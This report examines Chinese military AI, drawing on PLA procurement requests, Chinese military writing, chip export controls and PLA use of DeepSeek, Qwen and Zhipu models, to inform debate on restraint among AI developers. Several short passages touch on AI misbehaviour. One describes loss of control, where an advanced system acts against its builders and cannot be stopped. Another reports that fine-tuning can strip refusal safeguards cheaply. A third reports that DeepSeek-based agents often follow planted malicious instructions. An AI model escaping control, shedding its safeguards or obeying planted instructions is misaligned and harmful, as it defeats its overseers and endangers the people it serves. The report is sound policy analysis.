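# Chinese military AI research and the prospects for restraint among AI developers

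## What Chinese military AI is, and why it bears on restraint

Chinese military AI is the artificial intelligence that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) develops, buys and uses, including the work that Chinese companies and universities do for it. Examples include software that tracks ships, drones that fly in swarms, and programs that propose a course of action to a commander. Much of the work is secret, so AI companies and governments considering whether to slow down or accept common limits have to guess what the PLA would do in the meantime.

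The PLA is the army of the Chinese Communist Party, not of the Chinese state. Xi Jinping commands it as chairman of the Central Military Commission, the party's top military body, and he also chairs its state counterpart, according to The Rio Times' *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026). The commission had seven members in 2022 and now has two, Xi and General Zhang Shengmin. According to NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo and seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026), Xi had purged two of the country's top generals before the party raised Zhang to the Politburo, its top governing body, in October 2026. Zhang previously ran the military's anti-corruption investigations, according to Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?* Any Chinese promise about military AI would presumably need both men's approval.

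Money is less of a constraint than personnel. China's official defence budget for 2026 is 1.91 trillion yuan, or about $275 billion. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* cites a Washington consultancy's estimate that China spends more than America on military equipment. Neither figure shows how much goes to AI.

### Intelligentization and its target dates

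The PLA calls building AI into weapons, command and operations "intelligentization." It is the last of three stages, which Stokes (2024) defined for a commission of the US Congress in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*. Mechanization means fielding modern equipment, and informatization means linking that equipment to networks such as GPS. Intelligentization adds AI, big data, quantum computing and other new technologies across the whole force. In 2020 the party told the PLA to pursue all three together and to speed up their integration by 2027.

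Chinese military scholars describe modern war as a fight between systems, which helps explain the PLA's interest in AI. On this view, the PLA can attack the satellite links, data networks and supply lines that hold the American force together, rather than having to sink every ship. Finding those weak points during a battle means processing more information than staff officers could handle, and Stokes argues that only computers could do it fast enough.

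In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers related to the PLA. The Chinese writers want AI to strengthen "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it, by passing information faster between services and getting machines to work together. The researchers also found that many PLA decision-makers are starting to recognise that integrating AI will be hard and may create weaknesses an enemy could exploit.

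Three official dates frame the effort:

- 2027, the centenary of the PLA, for a set of goals that includes faster progress on intelligentization;
- 2035, by which the PLA should "basically complete" its modernization;
- the middle of the century, when it should be a "world-class" military.

People often mistake 2027, the date that causes the most alarm, for the year China plans to invade Taiwan. The US Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) concludes that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. But according to more recent American intelligence assessments, which The Straits Times' *China's Xi urges deeper anti-graft fight in military, Xinhua reports* mentions, Beijing has no current plan to invade that year and would prefer to gain control of the island without force.

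Xi restated the programme on 30 July 2026 at a Politburo study session, where the party's leaders hear a lecture and Xi then gives instructions. Sun Zheng, of the Central Military Commission's strategic planning office, gave the lecture. According to Xinhua's official English account, *Xi Focus* (2026), Xi called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and further work on the military's information network to "gradually establish an intelligent military system". He said combat capability remains the test of modernization. He also demanded the party's absolute leadership over the armed forces and better supervision of major projects to combat corruption.

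Xi's speech is about the strongest public evidence of intention one could expect, because he commands the army, but it is very weak evidence of capability. Xinhua's account contains no programme, budget or deadline for AI, and the word "gradually" suggests that the system Xi wants does not yet exist.

### Military-civil fusion

The Chinese-language account of the same session, Xinhua's *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十七次集体学习时强调* (2026), has a passage that is not in the English one. In it, Xi calls for a stronger "integrated national strategic system" and for close, orderly cooperation between the military and civilian authorities, with ministries and local governments strongly supporting the armed forces. This idea is close to military-civil fusion, China's policy of drawing civilian companies, universities and technology into military work, though Xi does not use that phrase.

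China's 2017 national AI plan made military-civilian integration one of its six key tasks, and in a July 2024 resolution the party promised to advance this fusion by reforming defence science and industry. American officials regard fusion as the PLA's main route to commercial advances. The Pentagon's 2025 report, quoted in DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025), describes it as a set of mechanisms that give the PLA "robust, continuous support" from academic and commercial AI developers.

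Stokes is rightly more careful, calling the policy's scope ambiguous in practice and describing the state as taking up *select* private advances. A policy of seeking access to every laboratory does not prove that any given laboratory has handed something over. But the ambiguity itself damages the prospects for restraint, because a Chinese company could sign a safety commitment in good faith and outsiders would still not know what the army was doing with the company's published models.

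### Where military AI and frontier models meet

Most military AI is narrow. A program that recognises tanks in radar images does only that, and it may run on a small chip inside a drone. Some drones contain little AI. Stokes notes that an uncrewed aircraft may be anything from a remote-controlled machine to one that chooses its own targets and fires. In early 2024 he judged that no PLA weapon appeared to have meaningful autonomy of that kind, though he found little public information about what the PLA had put into service.

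The public record has grown since, mainly through thousands of PLA purchase requests, summarised in The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. But these requests are evidence only of what the army wants. Experts interviewed for Euronews's *'AI is the key to global power status'* (2026) still considered the extent of China's military AI unclear, despite public displays of drones and "robot dogs".

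A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies build such models for customers of every kind, and the same model that can draft a contract or write software can also do military work that consists of text, code or analysis. Pentagon officials name three such uses: coding for cyber operations, answering questions for military decision-makers, and tailoring false or persuasive content for influence operations. PLA researchers had complained that the army lacked staff who knew foreign languages and cultures well enough to write convincing material for such operations, and a language model can fill much of that gap.

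The American armed forces are doing the same. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial models to its workforce, beginning with Google's Gemini, and announced that xAI's Grok models would follow.

A pause in training frontier models would have little effect on target recognition and drone autonomy. It would affect hacking, intelligence analysis and planning much more, and perhaps also how fast engineers write code for the narrow systems. So footage of Chinese robot dogs is poor evidence against a pause, and it would be much better to have evidence that Chinese military hackers or analysts depend on the newest general models.

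### Four routes to catastrophe

Military AI could make wars deadlier without causing a catastrophe, which here means death on an enormous scale or a change that later generations could not reverse. It might cause such a catastrophe in four ways.

The most familiar risk is escalation to a major or nuclear war. Qi (2026), who teaches international relations at Peking University, gives a Chinese account of how this could happen in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*. AI shortens the time for decisions, so a local clash can grow before anyone has checked what happened. Commanders may trust a recommendation based on bad data or an enemy's forgery. Better reconnaissance might also let the stronger country find the weaker one's nuclear missiles, and the weaker country might then feel that it must launch them before they are destroyed. Relevant evidence would include how officers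 treat AI recommendations in exercises and war games, and where AI is used in nuclear warning and command.

Mass harm could also come through a cyber or biological attack. The Department of War reports that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese cyberespionage campaign, gained access to critical infrastructure in the United States in 2024 and could disrupt the American military in a conflict. That access does not establish that the campaign needed AI. The department also lists biotechnology among the military technologies that China is accelerating, but this is far from evidence of an AI-assisted weapon. Forensic reports on how much of an intrusion a model carried out would help assess the risk, as would controlled trials of how much models help people through the steps of a biological attack.

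A third possibility is loss of control, in which an advanced system acts against its builders' intentions and they cannot stop it. Haste makes this more likely. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study of Chinese military writing, warns that states in a race may cut short the testing of AI-enabled weapons and deploy them before fully understanding their effects. Test results and incident records would be the direct evidence, but a secret programme does not publish them, so outsiders would have to reason from comparable systems elsewhere.

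Finally, even without an accident, one state might gain and keep a military lead so large that no other could resist it. To show that this was happening, an analyst would need evidence of a wide gap in capability and proof that the gap had produced forces that rivals could not counter. A higher score on a public benchmark would not be enough to show this.

These four dangers do not all justify the same policy. People who worry most about escalation or loss of control have good reason to want everybody to slow down, while those who worry most about dominance by a rival have a reason to hurry, at least if the rival will not slow down too. Much of the disagreement about restraint comes from weighing these dangers differently.

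### The arrangements, and the rival outside them

Restraint can take several forms, which bind different people. In a voluntary pause, a company chooses to delay training or releasing a model. Under common standards, several companies accept the same tests, safeguards or pace of development. Shared limits on military use would govern what armed forces may do with AI, for instance by keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons. Agreements between governments could cover any of these, backed by law and perhaps inspection.

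Each runs into the same difficulty when it leaves out a competitor. Suppose two American companies are level and a Chinese developer is eight months behind. If both American companies stop for six months, neither loses ground to the other and both gain time for safety work, but the Chinese developer may close most of the gap if it carries on. Either company could sincerely prefer a joint pause to a race and still refuse this one, because the pause excludes the competitor it fears. Governments reason the same way about armies.

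Game theorists have formally modeled this reasoning as a race. The everyday version assumes that the rival is close enough to catch up, that it is unwilling to stop even if the other side does, and that being overtaken would be worse than whatever might go wrong in a hurry. Any of these beliefs could be wrong, and secrecy makes them all hard to test. Stokes warns that China could make a breakthrough in secret and surprise the United States. Washington would also have trouble finding out if the PLA held back, though this problem gets less attention.

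Qi thinks the trap is worse than the usual security dilemma, in which two states that arm only for defence make each other less safe. He argues that both countries also want to use AI to change the balance in their favour. Each treats the other's new deployments as pressure and responds in kind, and neither is likely to make concessions unilaterally. They could "win the race but lose security". He still sees room for agreement where both fear the same outcome, and cites the 2024 joint position of Xi and President Biden that humans must keep control over nuclear weapons.

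### The same fear in China

Chinese military writers have described a feeling closer to dread than confidence, though Americans who argue for speed often assume that China is the confident side. *The US Factor* draws on all 140 articles in China's largest academic database with both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles, published between 1988 and 2022, many by officers and defence engineers. Ninety mentioned the United States, and the articles named it more often than all other countries combined.

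Chinese military interest in AI grew rapidly in 2015 and 2016. The Pentagon had announced its "Third Offset" strategy, a plan to keep its military edge through new technology, and then AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat leading human players at the board game Go. Wang Li, who worked for the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, drew the lesson in 2017: "Being backward means being under the control of others." Hu Xiaofeng, of the PLA's National Defence University, thought China could catch up in equipment and networks with time, but feared that falling behind in AI could mean lasting American dominance. "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up," he wrote, because a war might not allow the time.

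A small minority of the sample disagreed, including Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned in 2022 that hasty adoption of AI could bring the PLA "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". Such doubts may be more common than the sample suggests, because a search for articles on military AI will mostly find enthusiasts. The articles are also public and do not state official policy. They stop in 2022, and Chinese models have since narrowed the gap with American ones, so some of the anxiety may have faded.

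Both sides still fear falling behind, judging by Qi's essay of June 2026. The Department of War reports that Beijing sees a bipartisan consensus in Washington for containing China's rise, and that it regards American export controls on advanced technology as an attempt to hold back China's development. An official who believes that will see an American proposal for a joint pause as an attempt to preserve the American lead rather than as a neutral safety measure.

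## What the Chinese army has tried to buy

The most detailed public evidence of what the PLA wants from AI comes from its own purchase requests. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has collected thousands of them. *China's AI Arsenal*, an article by CSET researchers Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul in the March 2026 *Foreign Affairs*, describes findings from three years of requests. A longer report on the 2023 and 2024 requests, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), describes the method.

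PLA units publish these notices to attract bids from Chinese companies, especially those that have not sold to the army before. The researchers searched a larger pool of procurement documents for AI-related keywords and used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, to judge whether each match was actually about AI, which left more than 9,000 documents. The model translated these into English, and the researchers read a large subset and checked the translations against the Chinese.

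The figure of 9,000 overstates how much military AI there is. The researchers counted a document if the purchase might involve AI software, hardware that could run it, or only the collection and labelling of data, so a request for security cameras at a base could qualify. They did not count requests by technique or task, because many were vague and others covered several tasks, so the study does not show what share concerned drones or deepfakes. When the researchers report "many" requests of some kind, they are giving their impression from reading the documents.

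Outsiders also cannot easily check the study. The notices are no longer online, and the researchers do not cite individual documents because the material is sensitive, though they invite readers to write to them about sources.

### What the units asked for

The clearest theme in the requests is the sea. PLA units wanted AI to recognise submarines by their sound, help torpedoes home in on targets and produce three-dimensional images of small underwater objects. They also wanted a lot of basic oceanographic data, such as background noise, salinity and temperature layers. These data matter as much as the detection software, because a program cannot pick out a submarine until it has learned what the sea sounds like without one. The same data would also help fishing fleets and weather forecasters, and Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed a military or security purpose because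 the buyer was the PLA.

American submarines are generally harder to detect than Chinese ones and could matter a great deal in a war over Taiwan. According to The Decoder's summary of the *Foreign Affairs* article, the long-term goal is to track American submarines worldwide. Some of those submarines carry nuclear missiles and deter an attack because an enemy cannot find them, so tracking them would also affect the nuclear balance. The requests do not show that the PLA is close to being able to do this.

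CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, a study of contracts from 2020, already found PLA units and laboratories working on undersea surveillance and ways to jam American sensors. Its sample was far smaller, at nearly 350 contracts according to CSET's *Military-Civil Fusion*. Still, priorities that persist for several years are better evidence of intention than a single batch of notices.

The requests about space are harder to interpret because the notices were short and the Chinese word for "target" can mean any object that a sensor picks out. Units asked for software to work out a satellite's orbit and orientation, predict what it carries and notice when its orbit changes. They also wanted tools to detect and interfere with satellite signals. The *Foreign Affairs* article also lists small robots that would latch on to an enemy satellite and disable it. Software that follows a satellite could guide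 a weapon or prevent a collision, and some of these "algorithms" may be ordinary orbital mechanics with no AI.

CSET left most requests for drones and robots to a later report, so less detail is public. The *Foreign Affairs* article describes swarms that would identify, follow and attack targets on their own, as well as robot dogs and humanoid robots. One request in the *Wish List* was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once at distances of over 200 miles. In their review for RAND, Wang and colleagues note that Chinese state television reported in January 2026 that researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology were testing software that lets one operator control more than 200 drones. A swarm that keeps formation in a test may still lose formation under jamming. In Ukraine, people still fly most drones by hand.

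The requests for deepfakes (faked video, images or sound) are surprisingly explicit. One unit wanted a system that would build a library of samples in at least ten languages, then replace the faces and heads of people in a video with ones from the library. Another asked for four models to detect such fakes and three sets of test data. Some of the equipment was for use inside China, including portable deepfake systems for Tibet.

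PLA units also asked for many kinds of decision-support system, which analyse a situation and propose actions to a commander. Some would use news, social media and business data to predict unrest or political tension. Others would allocate resources, set military objectives or help find targets. Most advanced armies want such tools, but the PLA has a particular reason to want them, because its leaders distrust their own officers' judgment. They speak of "five incapables", which include officers being unable to assess a situation independently, make their own decisions or cope with the unexpected. An officer with those weaknesses may also be unable to tell when the software is wrong, which could be dangerous in a crisis.

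Many of the requests were mundane. One unit wanted more than 1,000 cameras, 250 drones and 130 pairs of translation glasses for a security system. Others wanted sea-fog forecasts, Ukrainian translation or routine network maintenance. Another wanted to search phones for WeChat and Alipay payments that would reveal gambling, quite possibly by its own soldiers. The study counts all of these requests as military AI, though very few are relevant to catastrophic risk.

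### How to read a purchase request

A purchase request shows that somebody in the PLA wanted something and expected to have money for it, but not that any company could build it. Most of the requests in the *Wish List* had small budgets, many had deadlines of three to six months, and the researchers found none for a major weapons system. The *Wish List* concludes that many were trials from which the PLA did not expect much. This seems right, since a worldwide submarine-tracking network can't be built in six months on a small budget. It is only mildly reassuring, though, because an army that runs many cheap trials can quickly find out what works.

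McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that in May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which are subject to American export controls. The laboratory wanted to use published models from DeepSeek and Alibaba in research on "electromagnetic-characterization" and "infrared-characterization" modelling, which presumably means modelling how objects appear to radar and heat sensors.

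One can infer from this that the laboratory still preferred American chips two and a half years after Washington restricted their export, and that it thought some supplier might be able to get them. It also appears to have seen a use for commercial language models in technical research.

The number of chips also indicates that the order was for a research group that wanted to use other people's models. The larger of the two models has about 70 billion parameters, which take up roughly 140 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so two chips could run the model and sixteen would leave plenty of room to adapt it. Companies use many thousands of such chips to train a frontier model.

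But the request does not show whether anyone supplied the chips, whether the research succeeded, whether it contributed to a weapon, or how many chips the rest of the PLA has. It therefore proves neither that the PLA runs on smuggled Nvidia hardware nor, despite the small number of chips requested, that the PLA has little computing power.

A large figure can also describe a modest amount of computing. In July 2024 a PLA unit sought 10 million "core hours" on a supercomputer, from a supplier that could also provide older Nvidia chips. A core hour is one processor core working for one hour. If the unit meant ordinary processor cores, 10 million hours would keep about 1,140 of them busy for a year, or perhaps ten to twenty modern servers.

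The most serious gap in CSET's collection is that it contains no classified documents. The PLA decides what to publish, and it advertises where it wants help from commercial companies, so the notices probably overrepresent software relative to the weapons that state arms manufacturers build. They may also understate the PLA's most advanced work, because a unit with a trusted secret supplier does not need to advertise.

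Contract awards are stronger evidence than requests because an award means that a supplier agreed to deliver. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers AI-related awards from the same two years. CSET counted 2,857 award notices and 1,560 winning organisations, of which only 338 won more than once. Suppliers from outside the traditional defence industry won 764 contracts, though state-owned conglomerates and their institutes received most of the money, according to Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China's army to rival the US*.

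Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests would not give a reliable success rate. The 9,000 include early notices of intent as well as formal tenders, so one purchase could appear more than once, and the PLA may not publish every award. An award also doesn't show that the product worked or that soldiers used it. CSET's researchers say they cannot measure how much of this technology the PLA has adopted.

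### The obstacles that Chinese experts described

Chinese specialists have written about the obstacles to turning these wishes into working systems. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 whose authors discussed obstacles. Twenty of these came from PLA institutions and 16 from the defence industry. Most of the authors believed that the United States was ahead.

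The complaints carry some weight because openly criticising the PLA can damage a career in China. But researchers who want funding have a reason to describe gaps that their own work would fill, and many of the critics worked outside the PLA and may not have known about its secret programmes. It therefore helps to compare their complaints with later evidence, especially the RAND review by Wang and colleagues, which covers January 2024 to July 2025. That review has limits too, because the researchers sometimes had to work from abstracts when journals did not offer full texts, and they had no reliable way to judge which articles mattered most to the PLA.

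The most concrete complaint was about data. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the military still kept some of its data on paper and seldom digitised it. Others said that the services struggled to share data, and that exercises were too small and tame to teach a machine about war. Later evidence confirms the problem. Papers in RAND's sample still reported a lack of good data on air combat and underwater conditions, and proposed collecting more, generating artificial data or using methods that need fewer examples. The *Foreign Affairs* article mentions two gaps: classified images of military equipment and the electromagnetic signatures of radars and weapons. The laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s may have been trying to fill the second gap by simulation.

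The requests for ocean measurements fit the same pattern. They show that the PLA is working on its data problem, which suggests that the problem is real and may shrink.

Combat experience will be much harder to acquire. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, and several of the writers Bresnick cites doubted that any amount of data could give a machine the experience its designers lacked. RAND's researchers note that the PLA has followed the war in Ukraine closely, but watching a war yields little of the sensor data that fighting one would. CSET's researchers think the PLA hopes to compensate with decision-support software, but the software would have to learn from the same limited experience.

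The writers Bresnick studied also distrusted the technology itself. They complained that nobody could explain an AI system's recommendations, that an enemy could fool it with doctored inputs, and that soldiers might rely on it too much. The later PLA writers shared these worries and also worried about language models that invent facts, hidden backdoors, and "information cocoons", in which an officer sees only what the algorithm selects. Several wanted better AI education for officers. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College stressed that a model cannot take responsibility for an action, so its users have to know what to ask and where its limits are.

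The two studies seem to conflict on one point. Most of the writers Bresnick studied feared that AI would make wars more likely or harder to contain, whereas RAND found little about escalation in the later PLA literature. This difference may reflect the studies' sources rather than a change in the PLA's views. Bresnick searched for articles that paired AI with terms such as "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability", which would turn up this concern. RAND's researchers read mostly engineering journals and army newspapers, whose writers have less reason to discuss it.

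The earlier authors said that China lacked common standards for testing intelligent weapons, that trials were expensive, and that no one could test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet. Since then, scholars at the PLA Army Research Institute have developed a way to assess how vulnerable different AI systems are. But neither CSET nor RAND has information about how PLA systems perform in tests. RAND found reports from several regions of units using AI in logistics, and many reports on training and simulation. It found only concepts, and no publicised results, in the PLA publications it reviewed on faster battlefield decisions and cooperating machines.

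### Chips and the Pentagon's account

Chips barely appear among the obstacles in the 2024 study because almost all of the articles it covers came out before October 2022, when the United States imposed export controls on advanced semiconductors. A few authors wanted China to make its own chips, and some complained of too little computing power to combine data from different sensors.

The obstacle has since grown, though its effect on the PLA is uncertain. The Pentagon concluded in its December 2025 annual report to Congress that the controls have constrained China's AI industry, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). It added that smuggling networks have probably let companies such as DeepSeek and Huawei obtain American chips for projects of potential military significance. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and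 2026, which suggests that the PLA cannot get as many Chinese chips as it wants.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that China does not need his company's chips to build its military, and that the PLA would avoid relying on them for security reasons. He has an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but the documents partly support him, since many require domestic technology. They also show that some units kept asking for Nvidia products. In December 2025 the Trump administration moved to allow licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, which may ease the shortage.

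According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon report also states that China has been catching up with the United States in generative AI. The department can draw on secret intelligence, so its judgment is valuable, but outsiders can't check it. The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows, according to Pentagon report* (2026) points out that the report covers developments only up to the start of 2025. Catching up in models is also different from putting them to military use, and the complaints about data and training suggest that the PLA finds military use harder.

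### Is there a military programme for general AI?

For anyone considering a pause, the most alarming possibility is that the PLA is secretly building general AI, which can match people at nearly all intellectual work, or superhuman AI, which surpasses them. CSET and RAND report no evidence of this. None of the requests CSET describes is for training a frontier model, and RAND's review does not describe a PLA project to build general or superhuman AI. The requests show the PLA adopting models from commercial companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. As far as McFaul and Bresnick know, those companies, not the Chinese government, develop the country's most capable models.

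The lack of a general AI programme in the open record is evidence against one only if such a programme would have left a trace there, and it probably would not have left one in public purchase requests. It would be large and secret, and the party would presumably give it to a trusted state institute or to a company under direct orders. CSET and RAND also did not set out to look for one.

The shortage of chips is somewhat better evidence against a secret military programme on the scale of China's leading AI companies. If export controls constrain those companies, such a programme would have to compete with them for scarce hardware. It is still far from impossible, because Xi could order the companies to hand over their chips.

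RAND's researchers also found that PLA authors wrote little about AI systems that act outside human control. The researchers could not tell why. The authors may not take the risk seriously, they may discuss it only in classified journals, or the PLA may leave the subject to civilian experts. An army close to building superhuman AI would probably worry about controlling it, but would surely keep those worries secret.

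The public record suggests that the PLA depends on civilian companies. It contains no good evidence of a hidden military project, though one could still exist. McFaul and Bresnick argue that if export controls slow China's commercial laboratories, they will slow the PLA too. The same reasoning would apply to an agreed slowdown if the Chinese laboratories joined it.

### Biological weapons

The evidence on AI and biological weapons is even thinner. Probasco and colleagues left medical systems out of their definition of AI-related purchases, so their search could have missed some biological work. The closest requests they found look defensive. One unit wanted a language model to monitor the internet for early signs of an outbreak, and another wanted an algorithm to monitor pathogens and give early warning.

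RAND found little in the PLA literature about AI and the spread of weapons of mass destruction, although some Chinese experts outside the military have discussed the subject. The journals on RAND's list cover weapons engineering, computing, automation and electronic warfare. Military biologists would have published elsewhere, if they published at all. Neither CSET nor RAND reports that the PLA is applying AI to biological weapons, but both looked in places where such work was unlikely to appear.

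## DeepSeek, Qwen and Zhipu in military use

A Chinese AI company can contribute to the PLA by working for it or by publishing a model that the PLA then downloads. The company's name appears in military documents either way, so the two are easy to confuse. DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models appear in PLA purchase requests. Zhipu, a Beijing company that also trades as Z.ai and makes the GLM models, faces more specific allegations of direct contact with the military.

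### The House report and its authors

On 20 November 2026 the House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. Most of its 50 or so pages are about American business. The committees spent seven months examining how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, use Chinese models, and the main findings concern price, dependence and copying. The PLA appears in the table of contents only in the title of an annex on Zhipu and the Cyberspace Force, its branch for cyber operations. The next annex begins on the same page, so this one is at most a page long. A classified annex at the end may contain better evidence, but outsiders can't check it.

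The committees advocate restrictions on Chinese AI models, and they headed their press release *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). Their Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, want to ban the models from federal systems and contract work and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Moolenaar seems to have made up his mind early. In the statement that opened the inquiry, quoted in Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*, he said both that Airbnb's and Anysphere's choice of Chinese models threatened critical infrastructure and that he looked forward to hearing from the two companies.

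The committees also consulted American frontier developers, who compete with the Chinese companies. None of this makes the claims false, and the committees received classified briefings that independent researchers did not. But they had little reason to look for innocent explanations. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, liked the committees' proposal that America build its own open-weight models, but found them "a bit handwavy" about the specific security risks of using Chinese ones.

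### What each claim supports

The most concrete claim concerns requests for servers able to run DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system. Such a request is good evidence that a unit was considering those models for command work, and it fits the PLA laboratory's request for sixteen Nvidia chips, which mentioned models from the same two developers. It does not show that anyone delivered the servers or what the models would do, since a command system might recommend targets or might only summarise reports and draft routine orders. It is hardly evidence about DeepSeek or Alibaba as companies, because the buyer can download their models for free and needs a supplier only for the hardware.

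The committees also point to cyber ranges with "intelligent attack". A cyber range is an imitation network where people practise attacking and defending computers. An army could use an automated attacker there to rehearse an assault on a power grid or to train its own defenders. The claim is some evidence of interest in automated hacking, but it does not link the ranges to any real operation.

Another claim is that models run on isolated networks, with no connection to the internet. Armies keep secrets on such networks, so a model installed there is probably meant for real work and not just for testing on public material. We don't know how well it does that work. We also don't know whether the developer helped install it, which is what matters for judging the company.

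According to World Journal's *CNN獨家：黑名單中企智譜 疑用Nvidia晶片練AI*, which relays a CNN story, the Select Committee found that people linked to a Chinese military hacking unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times. If the committee identified them correctly, the repeated visits suggest some kind of relationship, but they don't show which kind. The visitors might have been commissioning hacking tools, buying an office product or inspecting the company's security. "Linked to" could also describe either a serving officer or an outside contractor. Stronger evidence that Zhipu works for the unit would be a contract, a payment, or a military copy of a model that Zhipu had never published.

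Seyfferth (2026), on the German site Dr. Web, cites a Bloomberg report that four of Zhipu's founders worked on an AI project part-funded by an institute that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, considers close to Chinese intelligence. This makes it more plausible that the founders knew people in the security services, but it is not evidence that Zhipu's current models were built for those services. Outsiders also have to take MI5's view of the institute on trust.

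Judging by the public evidence, parts of the PLA likely want to use DeepSeek and Qwen, and some probably already do. There are also reasonable grounds to suspect that Zhipu has dealings with military hackers. The evidence does not establish that any of the three companies built a military system.

### The replies

The US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List in 2025, so the company needs a licence to buy advanced American chips and other technology. Zhipu says the listing has no basis in fact. In *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*, Popa (2026) reports that the founder, Tang Jie, argues that security in AI comes from openness and not from barriers. His argument defends publishing models but does not address who visits Zhipu's office.

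Beijing's answers are also general. After American officials accused China-linked hackers of using AI to enter government networks, China's embassy in Washington replied that Beijing opposes hacking and acts to stop it, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. In September, responding to allegations about the shipping company COSCO, the embassy also denied that the government requires Chinese companies to collect data abroad in ways that violate local laws. *GT exclusive* (Li and Feng, 2026) published that denial in the state-run Global Times. It should not be read as a statement about AI, and even if it is true, it would not cover a company that helps the PLA inside China, where doing so is legal.

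### How an army can use a model without its developer

Anyone can download an open-weight model, copy it to an isolated network and run it there. The developer receives no payment, sees none of the questions and cannot switch the model off. A company that keeps its model on its own servers has much more control, because every question passes through those servers and the company can close a suspicious customer's account.

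The user can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, to teach it military vocabulary or the format of an intelligence report. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests, for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A licence could forbid all this, but the developer would be unable to detect a breach on a secret network.

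Recorded Future (2025), a company that tracks cyber threats, judged that the PLA and China's defence industry had very likely built intelligence tools on models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, as well as Meta and OpenAI. The PLA's use of a model does not show that the model's developer works for the PLA, whether the developer is Chinese or American. The company also thought the PLA was probably concentrating on models fine-tuned for intelligence work, having noticed the limits of general ones.

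A fairly small unit could obtain the hardware to run such a model. Zhipu's GLM-5, released in February 2026, has 744 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they need about 1,490 gigabytes of memory, which takes nineteen H100 chips. Users commonly compress models to one byte per parameter, which loses some accuracy. GLM-5 would then fit on ten chips, so the sixteen that the PLA laboratory asked for would have been enough.

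A company that works for the army can do more than supply a model. Its engineers can adapt the model to classified data, fix it when it fails, and provide versions that nobody else has. The company may also let officers influence what the next model learns. This help would leave traces such as contracts, joint patents or staff with security clearances, which are better evidence of collaboration than a model's name in a tender.

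Other people also use these models without permission. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that CrowdStrike, an American security company, found that hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. An army that wanted to hide its role in an attack could use the same model as everyone else, making it harder to prove who was responsible.

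### The CNAS assessment

In June 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, published *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a broader assessment that examines seven Chinese developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. Remler distinguishes the danger that the Chinese Communist Party uses their systems directly from the danger that the systems spread worldwide and make other countries dependent on them. He concludes that the systems can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations.

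Remler's most useful argument is that Washington should assess what Chinese models can do, rather than how far they are behind American ones, as it usually does. A model that can carry out a cyber campaign is dangerous even if an American model could do it better. He complains that the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models by June, all late. The department's testing centre, CAISI (2026), has since assessed Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June.

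His argument is a problem for both sides of the debate about restraint. A pause in developing new models would not stop the PLA from using the ones it already has. But if those models are good enough for much of what the army wants, an American lead of a few months would not prevent that use either, and preserving the lead is a weaker reason to hurry.

Remler reports that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) built on DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. He presents this as a danger to foreign users, but it would also endanger the PLA if an enemy could plant instructions in the documents or messages that a military agent reads.

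### Nvidia chips

Running a published model takes a few servers, but developing a better one takes far more. Bloomberg reported in August 2026 that at least seven university laboratories that support the PLA had been trying to obtain advanced Nvidia chips. They include laboratories at Beihang University and Northwestern Polytechnical University, two leading engineering schools with an important role in China's defence industry. This is evidence that military researchers want these chips, though both universities also do plenty of civilian work.

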